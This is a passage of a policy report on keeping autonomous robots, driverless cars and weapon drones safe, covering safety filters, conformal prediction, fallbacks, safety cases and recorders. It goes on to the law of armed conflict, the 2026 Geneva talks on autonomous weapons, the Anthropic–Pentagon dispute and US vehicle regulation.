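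The calculation fails if the robot doesn't detect the person, because it then has no distance to put into the formula. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that the classical method implicitly assumes the robot perceives everything around it. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem by driving one small wheeled robot towards a crossing while a second approached behind a wall. The standard monitor did nothing until the second robot came into view, by which time the first could no longer avoid it.

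Their own monitor assumes that something may be moving in every hidden area, at up to a set speed, and allows a command only if the robot would still have an escape manoeuvre. In the same test, the robot steered away from the wall before it could see anything and reached the goal. In simulations with 100 random scenarios for each setting, one type of robot completed 86% of runs in the most crowded scenes and the other completed 70%. Both rates were higher than those of the rival methods that treated every safety rule as strict. Unsuccessful runs ended in a collision or left the robot with no permitted command.

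Kim and colleagues prove that the robot avoids every hidden obstacle that moves as they assume it will. Their simulations assumed that obstacles move no faster than 1 metre a second, which is slower than most people walk, so engineers would have to raise that limit for a real pavement and accept a more hesitant robot. The proof also applies to continuous checking, but the actual program checks only a limited number of future moments and could miss a violation between two of them.

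Real hardware departs from the mathematics in other ways. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot avoided a pedestrian, but sensor noise and an imperfect model of the robot briefly pushed its barrier value slightly below zero. Engineers therefore need a margin larger than the smallest safe distance.

A weapon's monitor could keep the weapon out of a circle around a hospital whose coordinates are stored on board. It could not protect an ambulance that the detector has labelled as an army truck, unless it could recognise ambulances without relying on the detector. Nobody appears to have published combat results for such a monitor.

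### Declining to act when unsure

Engineers can also design a machine not to act when its recognition is too uncertain. Raw confidence scores are unreliable, but conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold with a mathematical guarantee.

An engineer might start with 99 labelled pictures that the detector was not trained on. For each one, she calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the detector's confidence in the correct label. She sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7, as the threshold. For a new picture, the machine keeps every label whose score is 0.7 or less, meaning every label with at least 30% confidence. This set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

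This works because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of these are at or below the threshold. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the general threshold for n examples and a permitted miss rate α as the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. The guarantee holds for any detector, although a bad one will produce sets that contain many labels.

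If a drone's detector gives a vehicle 55% for "truck", 35% for "ambulance" and 10% for "tank", its set of likely labels is "truck" and "ambulance". Designers can make the drone break off its attack whenever this set contains a protected label such as "ambulance", but it will then also break off from many real army trucks.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all vehicles. If one vehicle in 20 is an ambulance, the sets could contain the right label for 93% of the other vehicles and only 40% of ambulances, and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers can calibrate separately on ambulances, but they need at least 9,999 pictures of them to guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

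The kind of example engineers use also affects which errors they can limit. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets an alarm for a two-armed robot using only its successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failures the alarm misses. In *How Well Do Latent World Models*, the guarantee limits the chance that a robot accepts a movement that would spill a bottle, which is more useful for safety.

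All of this assumes that new data resemble the calibration data. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their statistical pattern. Successive moments in one run break it because they are so alike, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs. *Foundational World Models* acknowledges that wear, drifting sensors and changed surroundings also break it. A change in the machine's own behaviour can too, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because robots that adopt new safety margins move differently and meet different situations. An enemy can also break it deliberately, for example by repainting trucks.

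The most thorough laboratory test involved people working beside a robot arm. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used cameras to predict where a person's joints would be over the next 0.4 seconds, and drew a sphere around each predicted position that should contain the joint 99.99% of the time. The arm moved only if it could then stop completely without entering the space the person might occupy.

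In recorded data, the spheres missed the joint 0.016% of the time, more than the intended 0.01%. The calibration and test data came from different people, which may explain the excess and shows how easily the condition can fail even in a laboratory. To estimate the danger, Thumm and colleagues placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a collision that the safety check had allowed. Without conformal calibration, 24,722 did. They calculate fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours if the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour.

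The industrial standard assumes that a person may move in any direction at 2 metres a second. The spheres' typical volume was 7.6 times smaller than the volume this assumption gives, so the arm could keep working closer to people. But the upper bound on dangerous failures was about six times lower with the standard's method. Neither calculation included movements faster than 2 metres a second, such as a sudden lunge.

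The system's separate detector for unfamiliar inputs removed only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, so most of the failures evidently came from inputs that didn't look strange. The detector may do better with truly strange scenes, since the test data were fairly ordinary. At the threshold used, it also flagged about 10% of ordinary inputs. Stopping each time would have made the robot nearly useless, so the robot kept using its previous prediction, which the guarantee does not strictly cover.

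In every test on a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, though the paper doesn't give the number of tests. There seem to be no field results for conformal prediction in fires, floods or combat.

### Stopping, landing and self-destruction

A machine that declines to act still needs a fallback, and the fallback can cause harm. A stopped car can block a fire station or stand on a railway crossing, and the Cruise robotaxi dragged the woman beneath it while pulling over. A better fallback depends on the scene, such as clearing a junction before stopping, but the car may need its fallback because it can no longer make out the scene.

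One design prepares the fallback while everything still works. The robot arm in Thumm and colleagues' tests attaches a stopping path to every movement and checks both together. If the next check fails, the arm follows the last path that passed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop. To use this design, it would always have to see at least that far along the road and choose a place to stop where it would not be in the way.

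Regulators can also measure fallbacks badly. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that draft UN rules required no report when a car completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a database of vehicle regulations. Under that wording, no one would have to report a robotaxi that completed its fallback by stopping across an ambulance bay. Draft guidance from May 2026 would help people move such a car, because cars would need a way to respond to an officer's instructions. GlobalAutoRegs notes that makers could provide this through remote staff or by letting the officer drive.

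Aircraft have no safe equivalent of standing still. A jammed quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs down, may come down on a crowd if it lands at once, and may have to cross the jammed area again to fly home.

A weapon has the added problem of a live warhead. If jamming cuts it off from its operator, it has to break off the attack by itself. It can then fly to empty ground chosen beforehand, disarm its warhead and land, or blow itself up in the air. Each option can go wrong. Fragments from a midair explosion fall on whoever is below, and a drone that lands intact may injure the person who finds it or give the enemy its software.

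An abort must also come early enough to work. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared will miss its aiming point by 20 metres if it turns away two seconds before impact, but by only 1.25 metres if it turns away half a second before. With an explosive warhead, a miss of 1.25 metres makes little difference.

There is no public record of how often autonomous drones abort successfully, but older weapons show why a single safety device may not be enough. A 1996 UN protocol on landmines requires that no more than 10% of certain mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup, typically a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup helps because it doesn't depend on the self-destruct mechanism. The M85 bomblet, which had only a self-destruct device, failed about 1% of the time in tests, but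 Norwegian People's Aid and its partners reported in 2007 that about 10% were left unexploded in southern Lebanon.

### Starting small

Developers can limit the harm from unforeseen faults by introducing a machine, or a new version of its software, in stages. If a fault causes one dangerous event in 10,000 trips and engineers need two weeks to find and correct it, a first stage of 50 cars that each make 20 trips a day will produce about 1.4 such events in that time. A fleet of 3,000 would produce 84.

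The drawback of staged deployment is that a small fleet takes longer to reveal a rare fault, and some faults appear only at scale. Fifty robotaxis would not have produced the queue for remote help that left Waymo's cars stuck in San Francisco. Developers also have to see the results before they expand, which was hard in Ukraine's reported test of ten drones without video. No published study seems to compare staged with sudden deployment, partly because the effect would be hard to isolate if companies that expand slowly are also more careful in other ways.

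### Written safety cases

Each stage needs some basis for deciding that the machine is ready for the next. One such basis is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The best-known standard for autonomous machines is UL 4600, first published in 2020. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, says in the announcement *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that the standard prescribes no particular technology and that both companies and independent assessors check conformity. UL says the standard also covers light drones.

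The UL 4600 standard lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. A company has to explain, for instance, what its truck does when mud covers a sensor, what tests support that answer and what risk remains. UL Standards & Engagement writes that a safety case for a whole fleet will deal with thousands of such questions. Gatik, which runs delivery trucks for Walmart and others, bases its safety case on UL 4600.

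Writing the argument down lets somebody find the weak step. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars won't block a junction for more than a minute in a power cut. That claim depends partly on remote staff answering within 30 seconds, and the evidence for this might be their average response time on normal days. A critical reader would ask how quickly they would answer if every traffic light in the city failed at once.

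A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, similarly warned NHTSA that safety cases for driverless cars could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants independent experts to review them and companies to keep their claims valid as the software changes.

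There are no public figures on whether companies that follow UL 4600 have fewer crashes. The standard's publisher promotes it as a competitive advantage, which is not evidence that it prevents injuries.

### Recorders

A data recorder can help engineers prevent future accidents, though it doesn't reduce the harm from the one it records. It typically keeps overwriting a short stretch of data until a trigger, such as a collision, makes it save the few seconds before and after. TRL, a British transport research company, says the data can show whether the person or the car was driving and whether a fallback followed its procedure.

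The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a recorder. A working group agreed that it must save camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would have only just covered the 5.6 seconds between the Uber car's first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the crash. It is far too short to capture a robotaxi blocking an ambulance for several minutes, and the recorder may not trigger at all if nothing touches the car. Recording for longer costs more, and CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from European parts suppliers, objects to the expense of storing non-essential data.

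Recorders have proved useful in investigating road incidents. Investigators could reconstruct how the Uber's software repeatedly relabelled Herzberg, and what query the Waymo in Austin sent about the school bus, only because the companies had kept the data.

An attack drone usually destroys its recorder when it hits something. The drone could transmit a final picture and the label its software had chosen, but that requires a radio link, and a signal can reveal the drone's position. A second drone could film the strike and fly home, but each strike would then need two aircraft. Armies also have good reason to encrypt any surviving data, and outside investigators could then read them only if the army provided the key.

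## What does the law require of autonomous weapons, and what have states agreed?

The general rules on attacks in the law of armed conflict cover autonomous weapons, although only the treaties on mines mention such weapons. Most of those rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, but the core rules bind them as customary law, which applies to states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

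### Applying the rules to one drone

Suppose a commander has an attack drone trained to recognise army trucks. It will fly without a radio link, search 10 kilometres of road for half an hour and hit the first vehicle its software identifies as one. The commander knows the kind of target but not which truck the drone will hit, or where.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. An army truck normally qualifies by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers qualifies by use, but the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that it may have gone back to carrying civilians before the strike. A detector that has learned what buses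 look like can't distinguish between these uses. The commander therefore has to choose a kind of target whose appearance is a good indication of its status, and check before launch for legally protected vehicles in the area that look like army trucks, such as military ambulances.

It is harder to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people than against trucks, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

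Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. A drone might be able to count the people near a truck, but it can't determine whether the truck is carrying an artillery battery's last shells or something of little military value. The commander has to decide in advance how much military value any truck the drone might attack would have, and whether it would still have that value half an hour later.

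Whether a strike is lawful also depends on where it lands. Suppose the truck is equally likely to be at any of 20 points on the road, and a strike at one of them, beside a market, would kill 20 civilians, while a strike at any other would kill none. The average is one civilian death per strike, which a commander might accept for a valuable target. But the ICRC holds that every strike the weapon could make has to be lawful. On that view, the commander must exclude the market from the search area or wait until it closes. A state could reply that the launch is the attack, so only the average matters. The protocol defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle which reading is right. The ICRC's seems better, since averaging would excuse killing 20 civilians at the market on the grounds that it was unlikely.

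Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Nobody can call off this drone, but that alone doesn't make it illegal, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either. A shell lands within a minute or two, though, while the drone may strike half an hour after anyone last looked at the road. The commander therefore has to estimate how long information about the road will stay reliable and limit the search to that time. If a piloted drone could do the job equally well, the duty to choose the less harmful method favours the piloted one.

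Finally, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to review any new weapon and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For this drone, the reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for an army truck, and in what light and weather. Retraining the software can change how often and when it makes that mistake, so an old review may not cover a new version. States don't have to publish their reviews, and many have no known procedure for carrying them out. Even a thorough review can't approve a particular mission, because the reviewers don't know the circumstances of that mission, such as the presence of the market.

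### What national policies add

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Choosing the weapon, the area and the time can count as judgement, so a person does not have to approve each strike. The directive sets no minimum level of judgement.

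The Pentagon's directive mainly adds procedure. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. Because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

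Ukraine's stated rule is stricter, since its defence ministry requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. International law doesn't require this, so Ukraine could drop the rule without breaking a treaty. Its reported tests near Bakhmut and in Crimea suggest it already makes exceptions. Britain took a position between the two in 2022, when it said it was unacceptable for weapons to select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

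### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in late February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

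Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. But he accepted that weapons that could do this might prove important for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. Pentagon officials answered that the law and their own policies already governed these uses, that they had no plans to use Claude in this way, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations.

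On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both preliminary rulings concerned the government's reprisals, and neither decided whether a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons were justified.

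The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should make the rules of war. It also gave an assurance that the law already covered the matter, but neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each strike or sets a maximum error rate. Anthropic's terms therefore prohibited uses that "any lawful purpose" would have allowed. It is also normal for a manufacturer to refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

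A supplier's restrictions have limited effect, though. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said that it too kept people responsible for the use of force. The Russian V2U reportedly uses a freely available object detector, which no company can withdraw.

### How the Geneva talks reached a text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

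In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" after each round. By September 2025, Brazil had declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55% of the total, which would have been enough under majority voting.

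With time running out in the experts' last session, In den Bosch proposed on Friday 4 September 2026 that delegates "stop the clock" and return at 7:30 that evening, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. They finished in the early hours of Saturday, though the report is officially dated Friday.

### Which weapons the text covers

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, calls this description a mixed success.

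The definition depends on what a system can do. Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch put on record that the purpose a system was designed for, or its main function, makes no difference. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape the definition by saying that its drone was built to destroy equipment, if the drone can kill people in the process. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which applies when the people planning the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular formation of tanks. If they give the weapon only a category and the software decides which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

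That explanation covers the drone that searches a road for army trucks. It apparently also covers the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike, if that drone did look for propane tanks by itself, even though its operators had chosen the petrol station. A swarm sent after one formation of tanks would fall outside the definition. But the explanation, like Directive 3000.09, leaves unclear how to classify the swarm once the tanks scatter.

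EJIL: Talk! identifies a different problem. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final text covers components "operating together". In a network where any of several sensors may supply the target, the weapon's components can change from one attack to the next. A surveillance sensor might then need a weapons review because it could supply a target. In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but the old one made it clearer which components reviewers had to include.

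### What it requires of people

The hardest argument was about the order of four words. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final report refers to "control and human judgement". "Human" applies to both nouns in the draft but only to "judgement" in the final report, so some of the control could come from a timer or a map boundary.

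The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows why the wording mattered to delegates. Israel's delegate objected that people could read the older phrase as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of how armed forces control their weapons. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody has time to step in. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both nouns.

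The ICRC's delegate agreed with Singapore that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. Time limits and map boundaries set before launch can help them do that. The main disagreement was over whether such measures are compulsory. The drafts listed several, including limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, a way to deactivate the weapon, and assurance that only a human can change its targets or mission. The ICRC described them as the minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada's delegate said they were not cumulative obligations, so a state could choose among them according to the situation. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

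Even if all the measures were compulsory, a commander could still set very loose limits. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that the draft gave no maximum area or duration.

The text became weaker in the final hours, and Human Rights Watch blames changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The changes removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC had asked delegates to keep the last four because they make human control meaningful. They were replaced by a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances "can be understood", according to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

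A requirement to understand a weapon's effects could still be demanding if states took it seriously. A state that has tested the truck-hunting drone only in summer cannot understand the effects of using it on a snowy road. But this requirement is harder to check than a reliability threshold, because a reviewer can measure reliability, whereas a state can assert that it understands its weapon.

Jammed drones are another weak point. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the report covers human control before and during an attack, but that once a drone loses contact, only the decisions made before launch remain. Humans can then control the weapon only through preset limits on targets, area and time, and the report gives no figures for these limits.

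Just before the report was adopted, Turkey's delegate recorded further reservations. In Turkey's view, the text creates no new obligations, does not require constant direct human control, and requires only the weapons reviews that each state is already obliged to carry out. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis for a treaty.

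### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report, and talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some countries settled for that word after refusing to accept "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

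The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate had said that states should choose their own forms of human control and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law. China's delegate had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few armies would want one. For example, a weapon would only count as unacceptable if nobody could switch it off.

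Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to JURIST, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. This is higher than the September figure of 76 partly because it includes states that are only open to negotiating.

European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted treaty talks at once, while Britain stressed an approach that could win broad support. Countries near Russia have been more cautious. Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine abstained when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in 2024.

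The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In November 2025 the same committee voted 156 to 5 to support completing the Geneva text with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called its outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group's task is for the first time to draft an instrument and not just its elements, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can also block one in 2028. Supporters could take the text outside the CCW, just as states banned anti-personnel mines outside it in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only to restrict them. The United States, Russia and China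 never joined that ban.

### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would restrict other autonomous weapons rather than ban them. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), use of these other weapons should be limited in area, duration and scale, and users should keep them away from civilians and be able to supervise and deactivate them.

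The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An earlier draft of the experts' text contained that limit, but states removed it. The ICRC reports that most existing autonomous weapons already attack only such objects, usually where no civilians are present, so many armies would have to give up little that they use today. However, the limit would bar them from using these weapons against infantry, the use for which drone makers in Ukraine and Russia may see the greatest demand. It would also have ruled out the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia as targets.

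### Does existing law suffice?

Russia is right that the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. The ICRC agrees, and holds that these rules already prohibit any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. But governments draw different conclusions from the same rules. Panama's delegate regards human control over autonomous weapons as the reason the talks began, while Turkey's says that references to control add no new standard. Neither view settles whether a two-hour search is too long, which a soldier may have to decide.

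A treaty could set a specific limit, as the CCW's mine protocol does with its maximum failure rate for self-destruct devices. The ICRC also argues in an advocacy paper that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns (ICRC (2026)). But this argument supports only a treaty with specific limits. If the experts spend two years restating that attacks must be proportionate, Russia's objection will be correct.

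### Can anyone verify a ban?

A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a person's approval before it attacks. Its owner may also be able to change that with a software update after the inspectors leave.

Rules on use are somewhat easier to verify, because use leaves evidence. Ukrainian investigators say they found target categories in the unencrypted code of recovered Russian drones, but an army that expected inspections would probably encrypt its code. A treaty could require states to keep launch records and the software version for each mission, although an army could falsify them.

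A ban can work even with weak verification. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. But blinding lasers were never very useful in battle, so armies had little reason to cheat. Autonomous drones that keep flying through jamming are useful every day, so the laser protocol is a poor guide to whether a ban on them would work.

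### Do early rules favour those who break them?

An army that obeys a ban on autonomous weapons may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Campaigners often cite the landmine treaty as a model, and it led most of its members to destroy their stockpiles. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. They would also have reason to worry about a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia ignored.

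How much a law-abiding army would lose depends on what the treaty prohibits. Terminal guidance, the source of most of the reported gain in Ukrainian hit rates, falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Interceptors that destroy incoming drones would also remain legal under the ICRC's proposals. An army would lose the ability to hunt soldiers with drones that have no link to an operator, which could be a serious loss for a country with few troops.

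The ICRC argues for acting early because states find it easier to give up weapons they don't yet depend on. It cites the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers. The chance to act early on autonomous drones may be nearly gone, since both sides in Ukraine are testing them.

### Must people make the decision to kill?

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) says that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On this view, someone should recognise the target as a person before killing them, and a machine can't. The objection applies even to lawful strikes that hit the right soldier, so a lower error rate would not answer it.

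Critics reply that people killed in war rarely receive that kind of recognition. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it. If a machine killed fewer civilians than frightened troops would, requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of that requirement can answer that the gunner at least decides to attack that trench at that moment, and could refuse.

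People who weigh dignity and lives saved differently will continue to disagree about the moral objection to autonomous weapons. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people and has little force against those that shoot down missiles. States removed the reference to ethics from the experts' report, but a ban on targeting people would address much of the objection without mentioning ethics.

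### Can unpredictable weapons meet existing law?

If commanders must judge the effects of an attack beforehand, they cannot lawfully use a weapon whose effects they cannot judge. There is broad agreement on this. The experts' draft of July 2026 prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and the final report keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

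States disagree about how much predictability is enough. The law requires feasible precautions and reasonable expectations, and Singapore's delegate said in Geneva that the standard is not "perfect prediction". Castellanos-Jankiewicz overstates the law when he writes that it requires a system's choices to be fully predicted and explained in advance, which he says is impossible with machine learning. Many detectors also stop learning before they are installed on a drone, although he describes machine-learning systems as adapting in real time. The ICRC considers software that keeps changing after activation particularly dangerous, and a ban on such software would be fairly easy for armies to accept.

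Artillery is also unpredictable, but gunners have measured roughly how far shells scatter at a given range and can keep that distance from a hospital. A learned detector's accuracy can change sharply from one road to the next, and nobody has published measurements of this variation for a drone that searches a town. A commander who launches such a drone therefore has little basis for the judgement the law requires.

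## What rules apply to civilian robots, drones and driverless vehicles?

Before deploying a machine, a company may need an operating permit or an authority's approval of the design, which carmakers call type approval. For many other products, the maker or an outside laboratory certifies that the design meets set requirements. After deployment, the regulator can demand incident reports, order a recall or suspend a permit. The table shows the main controls in the United States and the European Union.

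| Control | Driverless cars | Drones flying beyond the operator's sight | General-purpose robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the design | US: the maker certifies its own cars. EU: an authority approves each type | US: little for small drones. EU: depends on the risk of the flight | US: generally none. EU: usually the maker's own assessment |
| Permission to operate | Some US states, including California | Generally required in both | Usually none |
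| Incident reports | US: crashes | US: serious injuries and costly damage | Only under general workplace and product rules |
| Recall or suspension | Both | The regulator can withdraw permission | Recall under general product rules, but usually no permit to suspend |

### American road rules

In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve them before they go on sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes and mirrors and hardly address how software drives, so a robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all of them without any federal test of its driving. A company mainly needs federal permission if it leaves those controls out. Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has neither, received an exemption in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to a law firm's summary,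 *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026).

NHTSA's strongest powers apply after deployment. It can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall, which for software usually means an update. Its 2021 order, amended in June 2025, also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, the most serious within five days. The order doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

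Waymo's latest recalls show the limits of this approach. In November 2026 the company filed two, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, which its cars entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June over freeway construction zones. The other November recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. NHTSA doesn't test a software remedy before the company installs it, so the first independent evidence of whether it works may come from public roads.

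On 25 June 2026 the agency also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for closer oversight. Developers would have reported on their vehicles and made some of the results public. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, says NHTSA thought newer initiatives, including a larger exemption programme, served its aims better.

NHTSA plans to test how driverless cars behave. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable", but NHTSA's first step is only to ask for public comment. NHTSA is also paying $5 million towards a three-year project with an arm of SAE International to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, says the project should not replace binding rules. Developers can also tune a car to pass a repeatable test if they know it in advance.

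Several bills in Congress would change who makes the rules:

- The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states and cities from prohibiting driverless passenger cars.
- The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would let makers of driverless trucks rely on their own safety cases and let a federal agency override stricter state laws. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026).
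- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and obey orders to keep cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for behaviour around emergency crews.
- The AV Safety Data Act would make companies report mileage and encounters with police as well as crashes, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped*.

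In the summer of 2026, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* said Congress was unlikely to pass a framework for driverless passenger cars in its current session. Neither party had settled its position on lost driving jobs or on overriding state law.

### California's permits and emergency orders

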